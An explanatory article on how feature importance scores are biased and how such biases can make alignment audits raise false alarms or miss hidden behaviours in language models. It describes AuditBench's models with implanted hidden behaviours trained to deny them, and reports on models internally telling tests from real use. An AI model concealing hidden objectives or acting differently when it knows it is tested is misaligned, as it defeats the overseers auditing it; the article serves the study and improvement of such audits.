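# Systematic biases in feature importance and how they can mislead alignment audits

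## What is a feature importance score, and why do alignment auditors use one?

A feature importance score is a number that measures how much a machine-learning model depends on a particular input or internal component. For example, it might measure how much a loan model depends on the applicant's income, or how much a language model depends on one word of the prompt or one part of its network. Many of these scores began as tools for statisticians to check that predictions had a sensible basis. Researchers now apply related scores to the internals of large neural networks, partly to find behaviour that the developers never intended.

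A *feature* is anything that receives an importance score: an input variable, a token (the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit), a neuron, an attention head (a component that carries information from one token to another), or a direction inside the network. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed set of weights over that list, so a concept spread across many neurons can still correspond to a single direction. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of methods for studying networks' internals, defines internal features as directions and notes that single neurons are awkward units because they often respond to several unrelated concepts.

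Every score also needs a *target quantity*, meaning the thing the analyst wants it to measure, settled before anyone chooses a method. Write $\theta_j$ for the target quantity of feature $j$ and $\hat{s}_j$ for the score that a method returns. Then

$$\text{bias}_j = E[\hat{s}_j] - \theta_j, \qquad \text{variance}_j = E\big[(\hat{s}_j - E[\hat{s}_j])^2\big].$$

The expectation $E$ is an average over whatever could vary between runs, such as the sample of data, the random seed or the choice of prompts. Averaging over more runs reduces the variance but not the bias, so two analysts who repeat a biased measurement will agree with each other and both be wrong. A bias of equal size on every feature doesn't change the ranking, but a bias that differs between features can. For example, a feature with a true influence of 0.3 and a bias of 0.4 outranks one with a true influence of 0.5 and no bias,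 however much data the analyst collects.

### How the common scores work

Impurity importance belongs to decision trees. A tree sorts examples into ever smaller groups with questions such as "is income above 30,000?", and a good question leaves groups whose members mostly share one outcome. The Gini impurity $G(t) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ measures how mixed a group $t$ is, where $p_k$ is the share of the group with outcome $k$. It equals zero when all members have the same outcome. Impurity importance credits variable $j$ with the fall in impurity at every point where the tree splits on $j$:

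$$I_j = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\left[G(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}G(t_L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}G(t_R)\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $n_t$ is the number that reach group $t$, and $t_L$ and $t_R$ are the two groups that the split creates, with $n_L$ and $n_R$ members. A random forest combines many trees and averages the score across them. Training already produces every term, so the score takes almost no extra computation, but it comes from the same examples that the tree used to choose its splits.

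Permutation importance needs only the model's outputs and the true outcomes, and so works for any kind of model. The analyst shuffles the values of variable $j$ across examples, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the model's error $L$ rises:

$$P_j = E\big[L(y, f(\tilde{x}^{(j)}))\big] - E\big[L(y, f(x))\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the true outcome and $\tilde{x}^{(j)}$ an example with a shuffled value in place $j$.

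Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a shared cost among the players who ran it up. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out how researchers carried the idea over to models. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ the set of all features. Feature $i$ receives

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup i) - v(S)\big).$$

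The formula gives the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. It does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. An analyst can replace an absent feature with its value from a fixed reference input, called the baseline, or average the model's output over the examples in the data that share the values of the features present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that such choices can produce very different scores.

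Gradient attribution uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature, often multiplied by the feature's value: $x_i \,\partial f/\partial x_i$. A slope describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current input. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

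Ablation works on the inside of a network. The researcher overwrites the activation $h_c$ of some component $c$ with a substitute value $a$ and measures the change in a summary of the output $m$, such as the probability of a particular answer:

$$A_c = m(x) - m(x;\, h_c \leftarrow a).$$

The substitute may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on some other input. The last option is called activation patching. For instance, a researcher could record a component's activation while the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", paste it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

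A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a labelled property from the activations, for example whether a statement is true. It computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the procedure neither uses nor changes the model's output.

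A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes no labels. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry, or *latent*, is intended to stand for one concept. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the result:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

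ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $z_j$ is the activity of latent $j$, and $d_j$, a column of $W_{dec}$, is its direction. A common training objective is $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that most latents stay at zero. The objective has no term for what the model does next, so training an SAE produces features but doesn't rank them. The researcher may rank latents by their activity $z_j$, by a gradient or by the effect of ablating them.

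### Three questions behind one number

People often expect to answer three different questions with a single score. The first is which features the model uses, in the sense that changing them can change its output. The second is which features in the data help an observer predict the output, whether or not the model uses them. The third is which feature caused a behaviour in a particular case, in the sense that the behaviour would not have occurred if that feature had been different.

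A toy example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows that a feature can get a high importance score for the information it carries, even if the model doesn't use it. Their model computes $y^2$ and ignores its other input, $x$. In nearly every example in the data, $x = 1$ and $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Very rarely, $x = 5$ and $y = 5$. The model's output in the rare case is 25 and its average output is about 2.5, which leaves a difference of 22.5 to divide between the two features. One way to compute Shapley values is to add the features in random order and, at each step, average the output over the examples that match the features added so far. Either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ is enough to identify the rare case, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole 22.5 and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25.

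Whether that 11.25 is a mistake depends on what the analyst wants to know. The right score for $x$ is zero if the question is what the model uses, which makes the whole 11.25 bias, but $x$ deserves its credit if the question is what can be learned from the data. Unused variables can also receive credit on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of ten variables, yet this version of the Shapley value gave non-zero scores to the other seven. The version with a fixed baseline gave those seven zero.

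We can separate cause from use by adding a third input $z$, a coin flip equal to 0 or 1 that is unrelated to $x$ and $y$, and having the model compute $y^2 + z$. Suppose an auditor is worried about outputs above 20, which happen only in the rare case.

| Input | Does the model use it? | Does it help predict an output above 20? | In the rare case, would giving it another value from the data stop the behaviour? |
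|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | No | Yes | No |
| $y$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $z$ | Yes | No | No |

Each column picks out a different set of inputs, so no single ranking can be right for all three. A probe tests for information, while ablation and patching give evidence about cause because the researcher changes something and observes the result. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the whole field the same way, into approaches that observe a network and approaches that intervene on it.

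Deployed models can also represent information that has little effect on their behaviour. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, and that awareness of being tested had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A probe for "this is a test" could score very well on such a model while explaining little of its behaviour. Anthropic's later scoring scheme for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses a scale of 1 to 10. A state that is present inside the model but unconnected to anything it does scores 5 at most, and a score of 6 or higher requires a link to a concrete choice. cheema objects that the published figures still give little idea of how much, or in which direction,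 the awareness changes behaviour.

### Where rankings enter an alignment audit

An alignment audit investigates whether an AI system has hidden objectives or other unwanted behaviour. To test such audits, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. Further training made the models less likely to admit the behaviour when asked. The investigator, another language model, talks to the target model, may use one additional tool, and finishes with ten guesses at the implanted behaviour.

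Laboratories already use interpretability, the study of a model's internals, in audits of their own products. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used it in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor activations directly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described its shift towards directly solving practical problems.

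A model has too many internal components for an auditor to read them all. An SAE may have thousands or millions of latents, and individual neurons are just as plentiful. In November 2026, *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing network internals, announced 8.6 million neurons from just nine models. Auditors therefore sort the components by some score and read from the top. An auditor who reads the top fifty latents in a dictionary of 100,000 sees one in two thousand.

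The SAE tool in AuditBench is an example of this filtering. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each target model on 50 generic prompts, recorded the activations at one layer, and kept the top 50 latents at each token. A language model then judged whether the latents at each token shared a theme, and the tool discarded tokens that fell below a threshold, on the reasoning that an incoherent set is probably noise. This is a sensible way to reduce how much the investigator has to read, but it hides any latent that always ranks fifty-first, whatever its effect on the model's behaviour. It also hides any latent that activates only on a subject the generic prompts leave out, which is a real possibility for behaviours that surface only in specific contexts.

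Auditors also use ranking to work out what a latent stands for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a person or a model usually does this by studying the texts on which the latent is most active. Similarly, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found neurons useful for uncovering hidden behaviours and chose them partly by their top-activating passages. A latent's label can thus describe its strongest activations but fit its ordinary activity badly. Whatever the sorting score favours therefore affects both which latents the auditor chooses and how they are labelled.

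A misleading score can cause two kinds of error. In a *false alarm*, a latent with little influence on behaviour ranks high, and the auditor reports a motive that does not exist or blames a real behaviour on the wrong cause. In a *missed behaviour*, the latent that matters ranks too low to make the list, and the auditor clears a model that has a problem. The errors are linked when the list has a fixed length, because every latent that an inflated score lifts into the top fifty pushes another one out. An auditor who misses a latent may still find the behaviour, since several latents may carry traces of it and the auditor can also talk to the model, as the investigator in AuditBench always could.

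AuditBench mainly measures the second error. Sheshadri and colleagues count a run as a success if any of the ten guesses matches the implanted behaviour, so nine wrong guesses don't lower the score, and every target in the collection has an implanted behaviour to find. In a real audit, a wrong accusation wastes investigators' time and may lead developers to fix the wrong thing. A miss can be worse, because other judgements depend on the audit. For example, one of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely given the company's alignment assessment.

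As a safeguard, auditors usually check a finding with other methods. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, they got their first hint from the model's internals. They followed it up by altering the prompt and searching the training data, where they found faulty examples. Such checks can expose a false alarm, but they can't uncover a latent that was left off the list, because they start from a finding.

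## Why does a noise variable with many possible values look important in a tree model?

In *Unbiased Variable Importance for Random Forests*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic from sex, age, ticket class and the passenger's ID number in the data file. Impurity importance ranked the ID number third, above ticket class, even after Loecher shuffled the ID numbers among the passengers to remove any information they might have carried. Permutation importance ranked the ID number last.

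Ticket class has three values, while the ID number has a different value for every passenger. A variable's *cardinality* is the number of distinct values it can take. Impurity importance tends to rise with cardinality, whether or not the variable predicts anything.

### The best of many chance splits

*Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms* (Strobl, 2005) describes how a tree-growing algorithm chooses each split in two steps. For each variable, the algorithm first tries every possible cut and keeps the best one. It then compares these cuts across variables and uses the best of these for the split. A variable with two values allows one cut. A variable with four unordered categories allows seven, one for each way to divide the categories into two groups, and a variable with $K$ categories allows $2^{K-1}-1$. A continuous variable recorded for 120 people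 allows up to 119.

Suppose none of the variables is related to the outcome. Most cuts still lower the impurity slightly, since two groups of people rarely have exactly the same mix of outcomes, and a few cuts lower it a lot by luck. A variable with more possible cuts has more chances of a lucky one. If each cut had a 5% chance of looking impressive and the cuts were independent, a variable with seven cuts would produce at least one impressive cut 30% of the time. Cuts on the same variable overlap, so the real figure is between 5% and 30%. Impurity importance measures the improvement on the same examples that the algorithm used to pick the cut, and it isn't adjusted for the number of cuts the algorithm tried.

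We can calculate the size of the effect exactly for a simpler kind of split, which gives every category its own group. Let the outcome be binary with true impurity $G = 2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the two outcomes. The impurity measured in a group of $m$ examples averages $G(m-1)/m$. This is slightly too low, because the calculation replaces $p$ with the share observed in that same group. In a group of one the measured impurity is always zero. Before the split, then, the measured impurity of all $n$ examples averages $G(n-1)/n$. After sorting them by a noise variable with $K$ categories, with $m_k$ examples in category $k$, it averages

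$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m_k}{n}\cdot G\,\frac{m_k-1}{m_k} = G\,\frac{n-K}{n}.$$

The difference is $G(K-1)/n$. Dividing by the starting value gives the share of the impurity that pure noise removes on average:

$$\frac{G(K-1)/n}{G(n-1)/n} = \frac{K-1}{n-1}.$$

| Categories | Possible two-way cuts | Average share of impurity removed by the full grouping, $n = 120$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5% |
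| 10 | 511 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 524,287 | 16.0% |

The passenger ID is the extreme case. Each passenger has a different ID, so $K = n$ and every group holds one person. Splitting on the ID therefore removes 100% of the impurity, even though it carries no information about the outcome.

Most random forests split the data into two groups at a time, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. A two-way split fixed in advance removes 1/119 of the impurity on average, whichever noise variable it uses. Strobl concludes that the preference for variables with more categories then comes entirely from choosing the best split. The reduction from separating every category is still an upper limit, because merging categories can't lower the impurity. For 20 categories, the best single split therefore removes between 0.8% and 16% of the impurity on average, and the algorithm can split on the same variable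 again further down the tree to remove more.

Kim and Loh found in 2001 that trees also favour continuous variables with more missing values, even though each missing value leaves fewer cuts to try. The average gain from a fixed two-way cut on noise is $G/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of examples with a recorded value for variable $j$. Missing values make $n_j$ smaller, which raises both the average gain and its variability. Strobl infers that this increase outweighs the loss of cuts.

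### Bias in one score, extra variance in another

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, ran the experiment that most later work in this area reuses. They studied predictors that differ in number of categories or in "scale of measurement", which in this literature means the type of variable, such as continuous or categorical, and not its units. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres doesn't change how a tree splits the data, although units and magnitude do distort some other scores.

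Each simulated data set had 120 observations, a binary outcome and five predictors, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the *null case* the outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any predictor, so a sound importance score should have favoured none. In the *power case* the outcome depended only on the two-category predictor. Strobl and colleagues varied the strength of that dependence and simulated 1,000 data sets for each setting.

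Averaged over the 1,000 null data sets, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous variable and the variables with many categories. In the power case, it failed to identify the informative predictor even with the strongest signal, where the outcome occurred in 30% of one group and 70% of the other. That predictor's average score was only slightly higher than when it carried no information. When Loecher repeated the simulation with a somewhat weaker signal (35% and 65%), the informative variable had the lowest average score of the five.

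Permutation importance had a different problem. In the null case, its average was correctly close to zero for all five predictors, but the scores varied much more between data sets for the 20-category predictor than for the two-category one. Strobl and colleagues attribute the extra variance to the same preference for splitting on variables with many values. The algorithm uses them in more trees and nearer the top, where a split affects more examples, so shuffling one can change more predictions in either direction.

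A researcher usually has only one data set, and a ranking puts the largest scores first. A noise variable whose score varies widely around zero will therefore reach the top more often than one whose score varies little. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with several random seeds to see whether the ranking is stable. This averages out the randomness of the shuffling and the forest, but every run uses the same 120 observations, so a coincidence in those observations will persist.

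The table shows how often permutation importance ranked the informative predictor first. Choosing at random among five predictors would pick it 20% of the time. Strobl and colleagues recommend the "conditional inference forest" as the alternative.

| Outcome rate in the two groups | Standard forest, sampling with replacement | Conditional inference forest, with replacement | Conditional inference forest, without replacement |
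|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19.4% | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| 40% and 60% | 41.3% | 64.8% | 72.9% |
| 35% and 65% | 70.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| 30% and 70% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 99.4% |

With the weakest signal, the standard forest did no better than guessing. Dividing each score by its standard deviation, which the standard software did by default, raised the 19.4% only to 23.4%. The preference for many-valued variables also made predictions less accurate. At the strongest setting, the standard forest misclassified 40.3% of new examples, compared with 33.8% for the recommended forest. Even perfect knowledge of the rule would give an error rate of 30%.

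### Why sampling with replacement adds to the problem

A conditional inference forest separates the choice of variable from the choice of cut. At each step it tests every variable for association with the outcome, using a test that accounts for the number of categories, and picks the variable with the smallest p-value. A p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variable were pure noise. This procedure removes the advantage of having more possible cuts. However, Strobl and colleagues found that the forest still favoured variables with many categories when it used the usual sampling method.

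A standard forest trains each tree on a *bootstrap sample*, $n$ examples drawn with replacement from the original $n$. Some examples appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all. To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Strobl and colleagues applied an ordinary chi-square test of association to noise variables, without using a forest. On the original data, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for unrelated variables. On bootstrap samples of the same data, they shifted towards zero, and the shift was larger for variables with more categories.

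Any finite sample contains small accidental associations, and bootstrap sampling exaggerates them by duplicating some examples and dropping others. The effect is worse in small categories. Dropping one example changes the outcome rate much more in a category of six than in a category of 60. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the bootstrap sample grows with the original and the noise it adds stays in proportion to the noise already there.

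The remedy is to draw a smaller sample without replacement. Strobl and colleagues used 63.2% of the observations, to match the share of distinct examples in a bootstrap sample. Changing the sampling without changing the trees achieves little. The standard forest found the strongest signal 92.8% of the time with replacement and 91.9% without. The full remedy, which also uses conditional inference trees, takes longer to compute. On a data set of 876 plant RNA sites, the conditional inference forest without replacement took 4.82 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for the standard forest.

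### Why deep trees are worse

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, derived a limit on how much impurity importance noise variables can collect in total. Call this total $G_0$. For trees with at most $d$ levels of splits and at least $m$ examples in every final group, or *leaf*, trained on $n$ examples with $p$ variables,

$$E\Big[\sup_T G_0(T)\Big] \le C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}.$$

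The supremum is over every tree $T$ that meets those limits, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant $C$. The bound therefore shows how the bias scales, but not how large it is in a particular forest.

The proof counts the groups a tree could form. Each group is a box in the space of variables, and at most about $(np)^d$ boxes contain different sets of examples. The largest chance improvement among that many candidates grows with the logarithm of their number, which gives $d\log(np)$. This is divided by $m$ because averages over larger groups fluctuate less. If every variable has a limited number of categories, the $n$ inside the logarithm disappears, which is consistent with the weaker bias of variables with few possible values. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to $\log p/m$ for data without any signal, provided the leaves aren't too small, so the dependence on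 leaf size is a property of the score and not a result of a loose proof.

An ordinary split never raises the impurity of the training examples, so each split either adds to a variable's credit or leaves it unchanged. If every variable is noise and the tree keeps splitting until each leaf is pure, the noise variables get credit for all of the variation in the outcome. Forests often use trees this deep because averaging many of them predicts well. Loecher points out that averaging protects a forest's predictions, but not its default importance score, from overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data.

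A balanced tree on 1,000 examples has about ten levels and $m = 1$ if it is grown until each leaf holds a single example. If growth stops when leaves hold about 32 examples, the tree has five levels, and $d/m$ falls from 10 to about 0.16, so the bound shrinks by a factor of more than 60. Li and colleagues suggest using leaves larger than roughly $\sqrt{n}$, or computing importance from only the upper levels of a deep tree. The informative variables also lose some importance, though more slowly in their simulations. The theorem assumes that the noise variables are independent of the informative ones, and correlated predictors raise separate problems.

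### Scoring on examples that the tree has not seen

The examples that a tree's sample left out are its *out-of-bag* examples. They offer a free test set, but recalculating the impurity on them is not enough. Li and colleagues start from another way of writing impurity importance. Let $f_k(x_i)$ be the total amount by which splits on variable $k$ move the tree's prediction for example $i$. Then

$$I_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} f_k(x_i)\,y_i,$$

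where $D$ is the tree's training sample, $y_i$ is the outcome, and impurity means the variance of the outcome (half the Gini impurity when the outcome is 0 or 1). The score measures how far the movements agree with the outcomes. The correction keeps the movements that the tree learned and takes the average over out-of-bag examples instead.

Suppose a split on noise divides a group into two equal halves, and 70% of the training examples in the left half have the outcome, compared with 30% in the right. The tree raises its prediction by 0.2 on the left and lowers it by 0.2 on the right, so the split's score is $0.5(0.2)(0.7) - 0.5(0.2)(0.3) = 0.04$. Suppose the out-of-bag examples show the reverse, 30% on the left and 70% on the right. Recalculating the impurity still gives the split a score of 0.04, because the two halves still differ. The corrected score is $-0.04$, because the tree moved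 its predictions the wrong way. Over many noise splits, the positive and negative corrected scores cancel.

Li and colleagues tested the correction on 1,000 simulated examples with 50 variables, where variable $j$ had $j+1$ values. The five informative variables came from the ten with the fewest values, which is the hardest case for impurity importance. The figures below are AUCs, the probability that a randomly chosen informative variable outranks a randomly chosen noise variable, so guessing would give 0.5.

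| Score | Deep trees (leaves of 1) | Shallow trees (leaves of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity recalculated on out-of-bag examples | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Corrected out-of-bag score | 0.76 | 0.75 |

With deep trees, impurity importance ranked the variables almost backwards. Permutation importance did no better than guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal, which made the forest predict so poorly that shuffling an informative variable barely reduced its accuracy. When they weakened the signal further, in a regression task where the noise had 100 times the variance of the signal, the corrected score reached only 0.52, compared with 0.09 for impurity importance. Removing the bias was an improvement because it made the ranking uninformative instead of misleading,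 but it couldn't recover such a weak signal.

### Comparing a variable with its own noise score

Another approach is to measure what each variable would score if it were noise. Altmann and colleagues (2010), in *Permutation importance*, shuffle the outcomes, train a new forest and record every variable's importance, then repeat the process many times. Despite the title, their method doesn't shuffle one predictor at a time as ordinary permutation importance does. Shuffling the outcomes breaks every predictor's link with the outcome but leaves the relationships among the predictors intact. If $I_j$ is the original score and $I_j^{(r)}$ the score after shuffle $r$ of $R$, a simple p-value is

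$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{r : I_j^{(r)} \ge I_j\}}{R+1}.$$

A passenger ID would score about as high on shuffled survival records as on the real ones, so its p-value would not be significant despite its high raw score. In simulations, Altmann and colleagues found that noise variables did not receive significant p-values and that the method could identify informative variables among them. Researchers still use the approach. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data* (2025) applies a modified version to impurity importance in a study of hepatitis C detection.

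The method requires a new forest for every shuffle. A small p-value is evidence that a variable has some association with the outcome, but it doesn't measure how strong the association is, which an importance score seems to do. With enough data, even a very weak predictor can have a tiny p-value.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes a correction that requires less computation. It treats impurity importance as the sum of a true part and a part due only to the variable's structure. A shuffled copy of the variable has the same structure but no true importance, so subtracting the copy's score leaves an estimate of the true part. The copy preserves how often each category occurs as well as the number of categories. *Exploitation of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis* (2023) notes that variables with equal numbers of categories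 can still receive biased scores if the categories differ in frequency. This matters in genetics, where some variants are much more common than others.

Subtraction corrects for the average noise score but not for the spread of those scores. In the test by Li and colleagues, subtraction reached 0.56 with deep trees, compared with 0.12 for the raw score and 0.76 for their own correction. A p-value from shuffled outcomes also accounts for the spread, because it compares the score with the variable's whole range of noise scores.

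### SHAP values and fragile leaves

Newer scores for tree models have the same problem. SHAP, a popular set of methods, uses Shapley values to explain individual predictions, and analysts often average the absolute values to rank features overall. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Loecher found that SHAP also gave the Titanic passenger ID a non-zero score. SHAP strongly favoured the continuous variable and the variables with many categories in Strobl and colleagues' five-predictor design.

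Loecher counts the non-zero importance score for ID numbers as an error, and it is one if the score is meant to measure how much a variable reveals about survival. But a forest that has learned to split on ID numbers does change some of its predictions when the ID changes, so the score correctly describes a badly fitted model. Out-of-bag corrections remove the score because they measure whether the dependence improves predictions on new examples. An analyst who wants to know what the model responds to, useful or not, may need the uncorrected score.

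In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead examine how much a score could change if a few examples with unknown outcomes were added to the tree's leaves while its splits stayed fixed. Suppose $c$ of the $N$ examples in a leaf have the outcome, and $m$ unknown examples are added. The leaf's predicted probability could be as low as $c/(N+m)$, if none of the new examples has the outcome, or as high as $(c+m)/(N+m)$, if all of them do. If 60 of a leaf's 100 examples have the outcome, adding two examples gives a range of 0.588 to 0.608. If a leaf has only one example, and it has the outcome, adding two gives a range of 0.33 to 1. Because a SHAP value is a weighted sum of leaf values, the ranges for the leaves give a range for each variable's SHAP value. The cautious version of the score takes the value closest to zero in that range and averages its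 size over examples. Variables with many values can create small leaves, so their scores tend to shrink most.

In the five-predictor design, the cautious score reduced the importance of many-valued noise variables. In a larger test with 2,000 examples and 50 variables, its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for ordinary SHAP and 0.85 for a version computed on out-of-bag examples. The gain of 0.01 over ordinary SHAP, from five repetitions, is weak evidence of an improvement, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim to remove the bias completely. The intervals were more useful for identifying unstable scores. When Zhu and colleagues retrained random forests on 100 bootstrap samples from each of four real data sets, variables with wider intervals tended to have scores that changed more between forests, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. An analyst can therefore get a rough warning that a score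 is unstable without retraining the model or setting data aside.

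## Does the bias towards many-valued variables have a counterpart in neural networks?

The bias carries over only partly. Impurity importance favours many-valued variables because a tree tries every possible cut and keeps the best one. Gradients and ablations measure how a finished model responds when one feature changes, without searching over cuts, so having many possible values gives a feature no extra chances at a high score. Neural networks are still subject to the more general problem that anyone who compares many options on the same data and reports the best will tend to overstate it. This search usually happens outside the model, for example when a researcher picks one latent from a dictionary of thousands.

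### The best of 32,768 latents

Suppose an auditor has 200 prompts, half of them labelled deceptive, and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The auditor ranks the latents by how strongly their activity correlates with the label. Suppose also that the latents are independent of each other and none has anything to do with deception. The correlation between one noise latent and $n$ labels averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.071 here. We can estimate the strongest correlation among $M$ latents by finding the level that just one of them exceeds on average, in either direction:

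$$2M\,[1-\Phi(z)] = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; z \approx 4.17, \qquad |r|_{\max} \approx \frac{z}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4.17}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.3.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tested alone, a latent with a correlation of 0.3 would have a p-value of about 0.00002, but the auditor should expect to find roughly one like it in pure noise. At a 1% significance threshold, $0.01 \times 32{,}768 \approx 328$ latents would pass by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This raises the required correlation from 0.18 to about 0.35, so a latent with a true correlation of 0.3 would usually fail the test.

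Collecting more prompts reduces chance correlations much more than using a smaller dictionary does. With 2,000 prompts, the strongest chance correlation falls to 0.09. A dictionary ten times larger raises it only from 0.3 to 0.33.

Real latents are not independent, since many respond to related text. Dependence leaves the expected number of false positives at 328, because each noise latent still has a 1% chance of passing, but the number varies more between data sets. Dependence also lowers the strongest correlation expected by chance, to about 0.23 if the latents moved together in 1,000 independent groups. However, each group that passed by chance would then add about 33 latents to the list, and the auditor might mistake them for 33 separate pieces of evidence. Dependence between prompts makes the problem worse by raising the strongest chance correlation, which would exceed 0.5 if the 200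 prompts were close copies of 50 originals.

Which latents rank highly by chance depends on the score. A binary latent that is on for $m$ of the 200 prompts, all with the same label, has a correlation of $\sqrt{m/(200-m)}$ with the label. If it is on only once, its correlation can't exceed about 0.07. It must be on for at least 17 prompts to reach 0.3, so chance correlations that large come from latents that are active fairly often. If the auditor instead ranks latents by the share of their active prompts that are deceptive, rare latents are more likely to rank highly by chance. A noise latent that is active on five prompts has a 3% chance of a perfect score.

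In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. An uncorrected search through its activations on 300 film-review sentences found correlations with sentiment at several layers. Each was weak, so a standard correction would probably remove them. A probe trained on the same random network also beat chance, and failing to correct for the number of tests doesn't explain that result. A random network's activations still carry some information about the words it received, and words such as "awful" are informative about sentiment. To show that a model *learned* to represent sentiment, a researcher has to beat the score from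 the random network, which is harder than beating chance. Scores from a case with nothing to find, such as an untrained network or shuffled labels, are called a null baseline.

### Probes that can fit random labels

Training a probe is also a search over the probe's weights. With enough weights, a probe can memorise its training labels whatever the activations represent. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary has a random tag from the same set of 45, and keeps that tag wherever it appears. A probe can learn the random tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags, much as a tree can memorise passenger IDs. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real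 task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy over the linear one but lost most of the selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a similar probe scored slightly higher on the random version than on the real one. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

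Control tasks soon drew criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, which makes the control unnaturally easy to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded with the help of the activations, which penalises a probe for the effort it needs as well as for its mistakes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe looked unselective because it learned random tags with 74% accuracy, although another test had found it the most selective of the probes compared. Random tags depend only on the word, and activations carry information about the word, so success on the control task can come partly from the activations.

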